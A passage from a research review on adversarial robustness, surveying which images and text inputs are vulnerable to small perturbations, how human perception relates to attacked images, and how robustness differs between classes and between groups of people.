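Raina and Gales also trained a detector to predict which images would be universally attackable, including on a network it had never seen. For each of three networks, a small classifier learned to predict attackability from the network's features, and the detector averaged the three outputs. The test used new images and the Wide ResNet. For comparison, they ranked images by confidence, the probability that a network gives to its predicted class, using either the three known networks or the Wide ResNet itself. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that truly belong to the category with the share of the category that the detector finds:

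| Images to find | Attack that defines them | Wide ResNet's confidence | Confidence of the other three | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
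| Robust, CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

The detector beats the better confidence score by only about 0.02 at finding attackable images, but by more at finding robust ones. The high scores for attackable images are also less impressive than they look, because F1 depends on how common the category is. If a share p of images is attackable, flagging every image scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is one half.

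The same formula gives some evidence that networks tend to have the same weak images. No method scored above 0.018 at detecting images attackable on the Wide ResNet but on none of the other three networks. The researchers tried all cut-offs, including one that flags every image, and kept the best score, so such images can make up at most 0.9% of the test set. If half of all images were attackable on each network, independently of the other networks, the share would be about 6%.

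Raina and Gales also tested whether a defender could save effort by attacking only the weakest images during training. They trained the Wide ResNet further on attacked versions of some of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images they had held back. They selected the images at random, by the network's uncertainty, or by the detector's estimate of attackability. For every fraction of the images they tried, selection by the detector's estimate gave the most robust network under PGD at a budget of 0.03, and attacking 40% of the images was enough for competitive gains.

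This supports the claim that defence effort is most effective on some examples. But 4,000 out of 10,000 images is a large share, and the trial only added a round of adversarial training to an ordinary network, which is much less than training a robust network from the start. The evaluation also used only PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

For text, the agreement between attacks largely disappears. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the measurement on film reviews and on tweets labelled by emotion, using the language models BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and Electra. They used two attacks, TextFooler and BAE, which swap words while trying to preserve the meaning. For each attack, they ranked the texts by the smallest successful change, measured as the distance between numerical representations of the original and altered text.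 The rank correlations between the two attacks were between 0.03 and 0.17.

The detector worked for the attack it was trained on, scoring 0.281 for universally attackable reviews, against 0.110 for the better confidence measure. On reviews attacked with BAE, which it was not trained on, the detector and both confidence measures scored 0.555. Identical scores would be expected if each method did best by flagging every review.

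Raina and Gales also ran four attacks with their default settings on the film reviews. Each attack fooled the models on between 61% and 85% of the texts they had classified correctly, and at least one of the four succeeded on between 96% and 98% of these texts. On BERT, all four attacks failed on 3.9% of texts. That share would have been 19.3% if the other attacks had succeeded only on texts where the strongest one did, and 0.3% if the attacks had been independent.

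They attribute this to the different edits each attack permits. One may replace a word with a near neighbour in a table of word meanings, while another uses a language model to generate substitutes, so a sentence can have no usable substitutes under one attack but several under the other. The two attacks also measure distance differently, which probably lowers the rank correlations further. Image attacks produce more similar rankings, partly because they all search the same set of permitted changes. For text, there may be no single ranking from weak to strong until someone specifies the allowed edits.

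### Shared weaknesses and quirks of one network

Even if two networks have the same vulnerable images, attacks on those images may succeed for different reasons. Some attacks exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the right class but are so faint that a small perturbation can change them. Any network trained on the same data is likely to learn these features. Other attacks exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs and propose a way to distinguish the two kinds of attack.

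They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compare the copies' average prediction on the original image with their prediction on the attacked one. They divide the difference by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies, too, see something like the other class, so the attack has probably changed features that all the networks use. A score near 0 means that the copies hardly notice the change. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10, for a network with ordinary training and one with adversarial training:

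| Budget ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the defended network mostly exploit quirks of that network. This share depends on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off of 0.10, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum, but the share is still 26.1% with a cut-off of 0.05.

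The experiment sorts perturbations, not images, so it doesn't show that over a third of the attackable images would be safe on a retrained copy. A copy may classify an image correctly under the perturbation made for the original network but fail under a different perturbation of the same image. That would reconcile the result with Raina and Gales's finding that networks share most of their weak images. Making new attacks against the copies for each image would show whether this happens.

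The two studies are hard to compare directly. Crawford and colleagues' undefended network kept only 0.7% accuracy under perturbations of size 5/255, which is about 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Raina and Gales's F1 scores imply that at most 53% of CIFAR-10 images were attackable on their undefended Wide ResNet using PGD with a threshold of 0.03. Their PGD attack took only eight steps and may have missed many successful perturbations, or their pixel values may have been on a different scale. In either case, their ranking is more informative than their thresholds.

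### Distance is not everything

Two images can have the same margin but differ in how many of the perturbations around them fool the classifier. Successful perturbations may be confined to one narrow region around the first image but lie in almost every direction from the second. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measure this difference with what they call adversarial sparsity. For the ℓ∞ norm, they start from a random perturbation that raises or lowers each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by the full budget, and they put the values in a random order. An attacker then chooses the direction of change for the first m values in that order, while the rest keep their random changes. The sparsity is the smallest m at which the attack succeeds, averaged over 100 random starts. A higher sparsity means that successful perturbations are rarer.

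The average sparsity was 57 for an undefended network, so controlling about 2% of the pixel values was enough for an attack to succeed. For adversarially trained networks, the average was between 202 and 277, counting only the images on which they could still be attacked. If successful perturbations were scattered at random, each additional unit of sparsity would mean roughly half as many of them. Real perturbations probably cluster, so sparsity is better for comparing networks than for counting perturbations.

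Sparsity can reveal a defence's effect when robust accuracy does not change. Compressing images as JPEG files before classification left robust accuracy at zero but raised sparsity from 57 to 81, so it removed some successful perturbations around images that could still be attacked. Sparsity also varies greatly between images. Across 100 images on an undefended network, its standard deviation was 53, almost as large as the average, and the spread was wider for adversarially trained networks.

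Among defended networks, a small one trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 47.2% and a sparsity of 277 on its remaining attackable images, while a much larger one with a better training method had a robust accuracy of 65.8% but a sparsity of 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that many benchmark gains come from inputs that were already almost robust. When a better defence removes the last few successful perturbations around such an image, the image leaves the attackable set, and the set's average sparsity falls because that image's sparsity was high. For example, if five attackable images have sparsities of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400, the average is 230. Making the last two robust lowers it to 150, although no image has become easier to attack.

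This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study compared averages across networks of different sizes and did not follow the same images from one network to the next. Lower sparsity could also mean that the better networks are weaker on the images they still fail to protect. The pattern also has exceptions. A network trained with a one-step attack had the lowest robust accuracy of the defended group, 40.1%, but a sparsity of only 229. If the explanation is right, defenders have so far made most of their progress on images that needed only a little more protection, which does not help against an attacker who chooses the most vulnerable images.

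Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, also argue that distance to the boundary is not enough to measure an image's vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, they found that images at similar distances could need very different numbers of attack steps before the predicted label changed, and they treat an image that needs fewer steps as more vulnerable. However, the number of steps reflects how much computation a particular attack needs, which doesn't matter to an attacker with enough computing time. Their distances are also upper bounds obtained from attacks, so two images that seem equally far from the boundary may not be.

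They also propose measuring how much a prediction relies on fine detail. They remove the highest-frequency patterns from the image, then the next highest, until the prediction changes. If it changes early, the network was relying on fine detail, which attacks often target. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of this measure and the distance, so an image scores well only if it does well on both.

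To test the score, Nayak and colleagues used it to split the images into a trusted and an untrusted group. An adversarially trained network had misclassified 35.2% of the images in the untrusted group when distances came from PGD, compared with 23.5% when the split used distance alone and 29.8% when it used fine detail alone. The combined score is therefore better at finding the network's ordinary errors. The result is weaker evidence about attacks because, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out, a vulnerable image can lie on either side of the boundary, so a vulnerability score does not show whether the prediction is right. Nayak and colleagues make a good case that reliance on fine detail adds information, but they did not test whether it predicts which correctly classified images an attack can flip.

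### How many inputs are attackable

The best defended networks give the most favourable figures for the claim that few inputs are attackable. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The higher figure of 75.28% in Bunzel's compilation belongs to a model with an add-on called MeanSparse, and it holds only under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the add-on lowers it to 73.10%. (Measured against the ceiling of about 82% that Zhang and Evans estimated, the best models have therefore come slightly less than half of the way up from 66%, not more than half.) For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Bunzel gives figures for a leading model at the smaller budget of 4/255:

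| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attackable share of all images | Attackable share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 33% | 43% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17% | 21% |

The ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, so its reported robust accuracy may be a little too high. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records a drop in robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25% for a MeanSparse model under an adapted attack, similar to the drop on CIFAR-10.

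Even against one of the strongest defences available, attacks at the usual perturbation budgets can succeed on a fifth of CIFAR-10 test images, or about 2,000 photographs.

The evidence supports the claim much better at smaller budgets. The adversarially trained network in the study by Crawford and colleagues correctly classifies 87.8% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images. The attackable share was 4.6% at 3/255, 9.0% at 5/255, 26.2% at 8/255 and 73.6% at 16/255. These are probably underestimates, because each attack aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class. Still, the share rises almost sixfold between 3/255 and 8/255, so many of the images attackable at the usual budget have margins not far below it and do not form a separate group of exceptionally weak inputs.

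## Whether vulnerable examples are ambiguous ones

An image's input margin, its distance from the model's decision boundary, can be small for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, so that a slight change would also change the class a person sees. Or the image may be clear but the model's boundary is in the wrong place. Better training can correct only the second problem, by moving the boundary.

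The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a ground-truth classifier, which gives each input the label a person would give it. The boundary of this classifier is the true boundary. Under the textbook's definition, a perturbed image that the model misclassifies is an adversarial example only if it keeps the original's ground-truth class. Benchmarks rely on the assumption that this class stays the same, because nobody has a formula for the true label of a photograph.

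### Curves with a computable label

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by replacing photographs with 60-by-60-pixel drawings of a single curve. The network has to classify whether the curve crosses itself. To make a drawing, a program picks 1,200 random numbers that set the sizes, frequencies and phases of 300 sine waves. It adds the waves together, marks 100 points along the curve and joins them with straight segments. It can then compute exactly whether any two segments cross.

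The program can produce any number of labelled drawings. Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image network on 66,355,200 of them, using each only once, and it classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. Training on about 33,000 drawings gave an accuracy of only 89.35%.

They also measured how far each drawing is from the true boundary. They shifted its 1,200 numbers in a direction likely to change the label, redrew the curve and computed the label again. They tried nine sizes of shift, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest that created or removed a crossing. They chose the direction using a second network, trained on a different family of curves, so that the search would be less likely to repeat the errors of the network under study. The result is an upper bound on the distance, just as a margin found by an attack is.

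### Where the network's errors lay

Without any attack, 53% of the drawings the network misclassified were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, where a crossing is about to appear or disappear, compared with 6% of all drawings. The overall error rate was 1.25%, so the network misclassified roughly one in ten of the drawings that close to the boundary and one in 160 of the rest.

PGD perturbations of the pixels with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Because so many drawings were misclassified under attack, the misclassified ones were inevitably about as far from the true boundary as drawings in general.

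Nearly all of these perturbed images were also ones the drawing program would never produce. Kindermans and Staats therefore tried an attack that changes the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels, which always produces a valid curve, and recomputed the true label each time. The most damaging size of attack left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger shifts did less harm, partly because they often made the curve easier to read. The drawings the network misclassified under attack were closer to the true boundary than typical drawings, but not as close as those it misclassified without an attack.

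Finally, they trained a network on drawings with random noise added to every pixel. The noise typically had a length of 4.8, so a perturbation of length 0.15 stayed well inside the region the network had learned about. Accuracy under the same pixel attack was now 92.84%, so errors fell from about 87% of drawings to 7%. The remaining errors were almost as close to the true boundary as the network's ordinary mistakes.

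In this experiment, vulnerability became concentrated in ambiguous drawings only once the network was partly robust. Before that, a drawing's vulnerability was almost unrelated to its ambiguity. If the same is true of photographs, ambiguous ones should make up a growing share of the vulnerable set as defences improve.

Photographs may not behave so neatly. Noise training worked much less well for other researchers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Kindermans and Staats found it weaker even on their own drawings at a higher resolution. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the attack doubled in length to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy fell to 88.52%. The original attack was also small, since a length of 0.15 spread over 3,600 pixels is 0.0025 per pixel, less than a tenth of 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

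Curves also allow only one kind of ambiguity. Every curve either crosses itself or doesn't, so a drawing is difficult when a small change would change its label. A photograph can be ambiguous because it is blurred, or because it shows both a dog and a pile of cherries, and people may disagree about it however long they look. Kindermans and Staats judged by eye that the remaining errors were hard for people and ran no human trial. A synthetic task can show that vulnerable examples may be the ambiguous ones, but people have to look at the photographs to determine what proportion of the vulnerable ones are ambiguous.

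### How many attacked photographs also fool people

The most direct evidence is in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 each assigned the attacked images to one of the ten classes. The last column of the table assumes that they would also have been right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack:

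| Classifier | Correct on the 2,629 images | Estimated accuracy on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked network | 0% | 73.71% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 85.31% |
| Average person | 64% | 90.46% |

The average person therefore got about 36% of these images wrong. The same people were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the unperturbed images, so the perturbations caused most of their errors, and the rest came from pictures that were already difficult.

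Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the images that no longer showed their original class. They kept an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's failures and about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

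If a perturbation within the budget makes people see a different class, the original photograph was within that budget of the true boundary. So a substantial minority of the images that still fool this network are ambiguous in the same sense as the difficult curves. This does not explain the other 72%, since at least some raters could still recognise their original class. The count is also rough, because it comes from three people who worked on the project and includes images that the network gets wrong without an attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so about 630 of the 2,629 images must be of that kind.

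Images that are already ambiguous before an attack are more likely to fail under it, but they account for few of the failures. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that annotators disagreed to some extent on over a third of CIFAR-10 images, but the disagreement is usually slight. When Zhang and Evans removed the 2% of test images with the most disputed labels, the robust accuracy of one defended network rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that about 85% of the removed images had failed under attack, roughly twice the rate for the whole test set, but that they made up only about 4% of all failures.

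### Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

Perturbations made against undefended networks have little effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, participants choosing between two classes picked the one favoured by a tiny perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network picked it on 85.3%.

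The effect is much larger when the perturbation comes from a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. When the photographs had perturbations of length 30 made with an adversarially trained network, people failed to report the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same length made with an ordinary network barely affected their answers. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

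This is likely because adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, so an attacker has to alter the visible features it still uses. The result with the curves fits this explanation, since the errors that survived noise training were on difficult drawings. But a perturbation length of 30 is ten times the budget used to train the robust network, and about two and a half times the length of a perturbation that changes every value in these images by 8/255. The 90% figure therefore describes perturbations found using a robust network and a large budget, and doesn't show how many photographs are ambiguous at the usual budget.

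For attacks within the usual budget, there is little evidence beyond CIFAR-10. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing an audience two CIFAR-100 images attacked at 8/255. The audience mostly saw the house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the network did. Two hand-picked images can show only that this happens. People also notice many perturbations without being misled by them. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants recognised over 80% of images perturbed at 8/255 as altered, but this result does not show whether they could still name the object.

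Other kinds of attack barely affect people's accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays geometric masks over photographs. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply from the easy level onwards. Since people could still identify the images, ambiguity can't explain the networks' failures.

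### A ceiling of about 90%

If some attacked images no longer show their original class, a classifier that sees as people do will lose marks on them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the human estimate of 90.46% suggests a ceiling of about 90% for such a classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure by another route. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and extrapolated the trend to unlimited computing power and perfect data, which gave a limit of about 90%. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. An alternative formula that they fitted to their results implies a limit of about 87% when converted to accuracy in the same way. (Zhang and Evans's ceiling of about 82% is not comparable, because it applies only to classifiers with at least 8% clean error.)

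The true ceiling for a classifier that sees as people do could be lower than 90%, because the estimate assumes that people would classify all of the remaining 7,371 photographs correctly. The attacks targeted a network, and attacks designed for human vision might change what people see in some of those photographs.

A network could also score above 90% by making errors that benchmarks count as correct. If an attack really turns a horse into a dog, a network that still answers "horse" is marked right. This already happens with handwritten digits. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used 40 people to identify digits whose meaning had changed within the budget, then checked whether networks agreed with the new labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) produced such digits that adversarially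 trained networks, and even networks with certificates of robustness, labelled differently from people. The certificates were still valid because the predictions had not changed, even though the correct labels had.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests an extreme case, using large, visible perturbations. The attacked network still labeled every CIFAR-10 image correctly, while a separate recognition model, used as a proxy for people, labeled only about 49% correctly. A pilot with five people found an effect in the same direction, and adversarial training did not prevent it.

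Bartoldson and colleagues suggest dropping invalid images from the benchmark. Without them, their network scores 79.49% and the average person an estimated 96.46%, so ambiguity does not explain the remaining 17-point gap. Their preliminary results also show that the weaker attacks used in training can produce invalid images, including a horse that looks partly like a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network to label the altered image a horse. A defence that concentrates on boundary examples may train on invalid images more often.

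### The robust boundary is still not the human one

Even robust networks have class boundaries in places where people would not put them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a given class with over 90% confidence. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. When the region of images assigned to a class spreads this widely, it is likely to pass close to clear pictures of other classes. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best remained far above the figure for photographs.

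Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust networks with people. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet networks disagreed, with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to divide it from another network. The average had to be one half, because the two networks always gave opposite answers. But none of the four did clearly better than the others, even though people largely agreed with one another.

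A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues tested the boundary in regions that adversarial training does not directly control, because these pictures are not small perturbations of photographs. The match may be better close to real photographs, but the CIFAR-10 ratings suggest that even there, a small margin under a robust network more often reflects a misplaced boundary than an ambiguous picture.

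## Robustness gaps between classes and between groups of people

The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network is an average over ten classes, whose individual accuracies can differ widely. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet18, a common mid-sized image network, with PGD adversarial training. With no attack, the network correctly classified 93% of automobiles and 65% of cats. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, it correctly classified 67% of automobiles and 17% of cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, so a shortage of cat pictures can't explain the difference.

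### How much one weak class adds to the total

Xu and colleagues list the ordinary and robust errors of four classes, and subtracting one from the other gives the attackable shares. (Their figures vary by a point or two from one part of the paper to another.)

| Class | Ordinary error | Attackable share of all images | Robust error | Attackable share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
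| Cat | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% | 73% |
| Dog | 26.9% | 39.5% | 66.4% | 54% |
| Ship | 6.4% | 34.4% | 40.8% | 37% |
| Automobile | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% | 30% |

The robust error for cats is 48.4 percentage points higher than for automobiles. More than half of that gap (28.7 points) comes from images the network misclassifies even without an attack, and the other 19.7 points come from images it misclassifies only when attacked.

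Cats also make up only about 12% of the attackable images, compared with the 10% that an even spread over the classes would give. The network's average ordinary error was 15.5% and its average robust error 56.4%, so 40.9% of the test set, or about 4,090 images, was attackable. About 480 of these are cats. In at least one other class, a higher proportion of images was attackable than among cats, at 55.9%. If a defence made every attackable cat robust and changed nothing else, overall robust accuracy would rise from 43.6% to 48.4%.

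The gap matters more if the attacker can choose the class, because they can then target cats, and attacks succeed on 73% of the cats that the network classifies correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving system that is robust on average but weak on the class "human".

Lowering the average robust error does not remove the gap between classes. When Xu and colleagues used TRADES with a strong penalty on predictions that change under attack, average robust error fell from 56.4% to 49.3%, and the worst class's error from 82.7% to 77.6%. They found similar gaps with a larger network, with ℓ2 attacks, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. After PGD training on SVHN, the average robust error was 46.4% and the worst class's was 73.7%.

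### The same classes are weak in other networks

Benz and colleagues recorded how far each class's accuracy lay above or below a network's average, then calculated the cosine similarity between these patterns for different networks. The similarity is 1 when two networks do better and worse on the same classes in the same proportions. For CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, it was above 0.93 for every pair of architectures. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay had little effect on the pattern, and similarities were above 0.97. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks had similarities above 0.92.

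Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, tested four defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10. In all 20 combinations, automobiles had the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest. The size of the gap depended heavily on the attack, however. The table gives robust accuracy for their network with PGD adversarial training. The transfer attack uses perturbations made for a different network, and FGSM takes a single gradient step:

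| Attack | All classes | Automobile | Cat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80.2% | 87.7% | 68.3% | 19.4 points |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 81.2% | 41.5% | 39.7 points |
| PGD | 52.1% | 71.6% | 25.3% | 46.3 points |

Audits with weak attacks can therefore seriously understate the weakest class's vulnerability. Even PGD can be too weak for some defences. Tian and colleagues built a variant that multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which sharpens probabilities that would otherwise be too evenly spread to guide the attack. Against a defence called hypersphere embedding, this variant lowered robust accuracy on automobiles from 79.3% to 71.8%, on cats from 34.5% to 17.6%, and on deer from 47.9% to 23.0%. On the PGD-trained network, it lowered accuracy on cats by only 0.1 points. Xu and colleagues' figures come from a network trained in a similar way, so the gap they found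 is probably not due to a weak attack.

Cats are the weakest class in all three audits, but the second-weakest varies. Dogs had the second-highest ordinary error in Xu and colleagues' network before adversarial training. In the PGD row above, deer (36.7%) are slightly weaker than dogs (38.6%). *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also names cats and deer as the most vulnerable classes of an adversarially trained ResNet18.

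### Whether the gap exists before adversarial training

The early audits seem to disagree about how much classes differ in networks with ordinary training. Xu and colleagues call the differences negligible, while Benz and colleagues report that they already exist and grow with adversarial training.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of attack budget. At 8/255, the undefended network of Xu and colleagues misclassified every image of every class, so the attack could not show any difference in robustness between classes. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) estimated how far images lie from the decision boundary in CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, and found that some classes were closer to it than others. A robustness gap therefore exists before adversarial training, but detecting it with an attack requires a smaller budget than usual.

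Clean accuracy allows a fairer comparison of ordinary and adversarial training. In the networks of Xu and colleagues, the difference in clean error between cats and automobiles was 9.5 percentage points after ordinary training and 28.7 after adversarial training. The ratio of the two error rates hardly changed, going from 6.3 (11.3% for cats and 1.8% for automobiles) to 5.7. Adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates, which added many more errors for cats because their error rate was already higher.

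Tian and colleagues report larger increases, but they compare clean accuracy after ordinary training with robust accuracy after adversarial training. The difference between the best and worst classes rises from 1 to 6 points on MNIST, from 5 to 37 on SVHN, from 11 to 53 on CIFAR-10 and from 68 to 78 on ImageNet. Part of each increase comes from the attack and would appear even without adversarial training.

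### Scoring classes without attacks

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, brought the audits of classes up to date with a method that needs no attacks. They build on the GREAT Score, a measure of a network's overall robustness that Li, Chen and Ho published in 2024. For an image x with true class y, the score is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\;0\Big\}$$

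where p is the network's confidence in each class. If a network gives a picture of a cat a confidence of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the score is 1.25 × 0.3, or about 0.38. If "dog" gets the higher confidence, the prediction is wrong and the score is 0. The score for cats is the average over all pictures of cats, and the average of the class scores, weighted by class size, gives back the overall score.

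For an arbitrary network, g can't be a certified lower bound on the straight-line distance that an attacker must cover, although Shah and colleagues describe it as one. They divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the confidences. With the usual softmax confidences, a very small temperature pushes the confidence in the predicted class towards 1, so the score of every correctly classified image approaches 1.25. Dividing all the logits by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the decision boundary does not move. Even a correctly classified image right beside the boundary would then have a "certified" distance of about 1.25.

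The score is better understood as a measure of confidence, much like the logit margin, though it does contain information about robustness. Shah and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched the models' scores to their clean accuracies, and the resulting scores for 17 CIFAR-10 models had a rank correlation of 0.87 with robust accuracy on RobustBench. Comparing classes within one model is riskier, because Ngnawé and colleagues found that in a network where the logit margin was a poor guide to distance to the decision boundary, the margin's reliability also varied between classes.

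The audit applied a recent method to older models. It covered 17 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks and five ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Judging by their names, most of these models date from about 2019 to 2021. The best of the ImageNet models has a robust accuracy of 38.14%, far below the 62.12% of the leading model in Bunzel's compilation.

Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. Automobiles had the highest score in ten models, horses in five and trucks in two. Dogs may have ranked last in those four models by chance, since cats scored at most 0.015 higher. Under the paper's error bound, each class score could be off by up to 0.069 with 1,000 images per class.

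Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 models. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures relative inequality and is 0 when all classes have the same score:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean score | Best class | Worst class | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.32% | 0.465 | 0.616 | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
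| Wu2020 | 73.66% | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.194 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 0.488 | 0.652 | 0.218 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom2019 | 69.24% | 0.126 | 0.258 | 0.024 | 0.234 | 0.327 |

Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have almost the same robust accuracy, but the gap is nearly four times as large in Augustin2020. That model is more confident overall, which widens the differences between its scores. But its classes are more equal than Wu2020's when measured by the Gini coefficient. The gap also grows with robust accuracy across the five ImageNet models, from 1.13 to 1.23, while the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.30.

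So the conclusion holds for absolute gaps but not for relative ones. These scores also give no evidence that weak classes get worse as models improve. Cats in Rebuffi_extra, the most robust CIFAR-10 model, score 0.283, higher than the best class of Engstrom2019.

The ImageNet gaps are also less certain than the CIFAR-10 gaps. With a thousand classes and about 50 test images in each, the same error bound becomes roughly 0.41. Choosing the highest and lowest of a thousand noisy scores tends to exaggerate the difference between them. Two of the five ImageNet models have at least one class with a score of 0.000, and the class "viaduct" has the lowest score in three of the five.

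### Groups inside a class

The groups in the audits so far are the classes that the network predicts. Nanda and colleagues wanted a measure that also works for groups the network was never asked to recognise, such as people of a particular race in a system that estimates age. They say that a classifier shows robustness bias if the members of one group are significantly closer to the decision boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else. For a group P and a perturbation budget ε, the measure is

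$$RB(P,\varepsilon)=\Big|\Pr\{d(x)>\varepsilon \mid x\in P,\ \hat y=y\}-\Pr\{d(x)>\varepsilon \mid x\notin P,\ \hat y=y\}\Big|$$

where d(x) is the input margin and ŷ the prediction. Both probabilities cover only correctly classified inputs, so the measure leaves out ordinary errors. The errors that Xu and colleagues report can serve as an example. Attacks at 8/255 fail on about 27% of the correctly classified cats and on about 54% of the correctly classified images of the other nine classes, so the robustness bias for cats is about 0.27. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the value alone does not show whether the group is better or worse protected.

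Nanda and colleagues use a toy figure to show that this bias can't be detected from accuracy. The figure has two classes, blue and green, and each class contains round points and crosses. One classifier labels every point correctly, but at a given attack budget, 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses are attackable. A second classifier also labels every point correctly, and 30% of each group is attackable. In this example, the second classifier is fairer because it makes the round points much safer without making the crosses more vulnerable, but the two classifiers have the same accuracy.

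An audit by class can miss such a bias as well. In slides for a 2021 talk on the work, Nanda and colleagues show a classifier for which half of the red points and half of the blue points are robust, so the two classes look equally safe. When the same points are grouped by shape, two thirds of the circles are robust but only one third of the crosses are.

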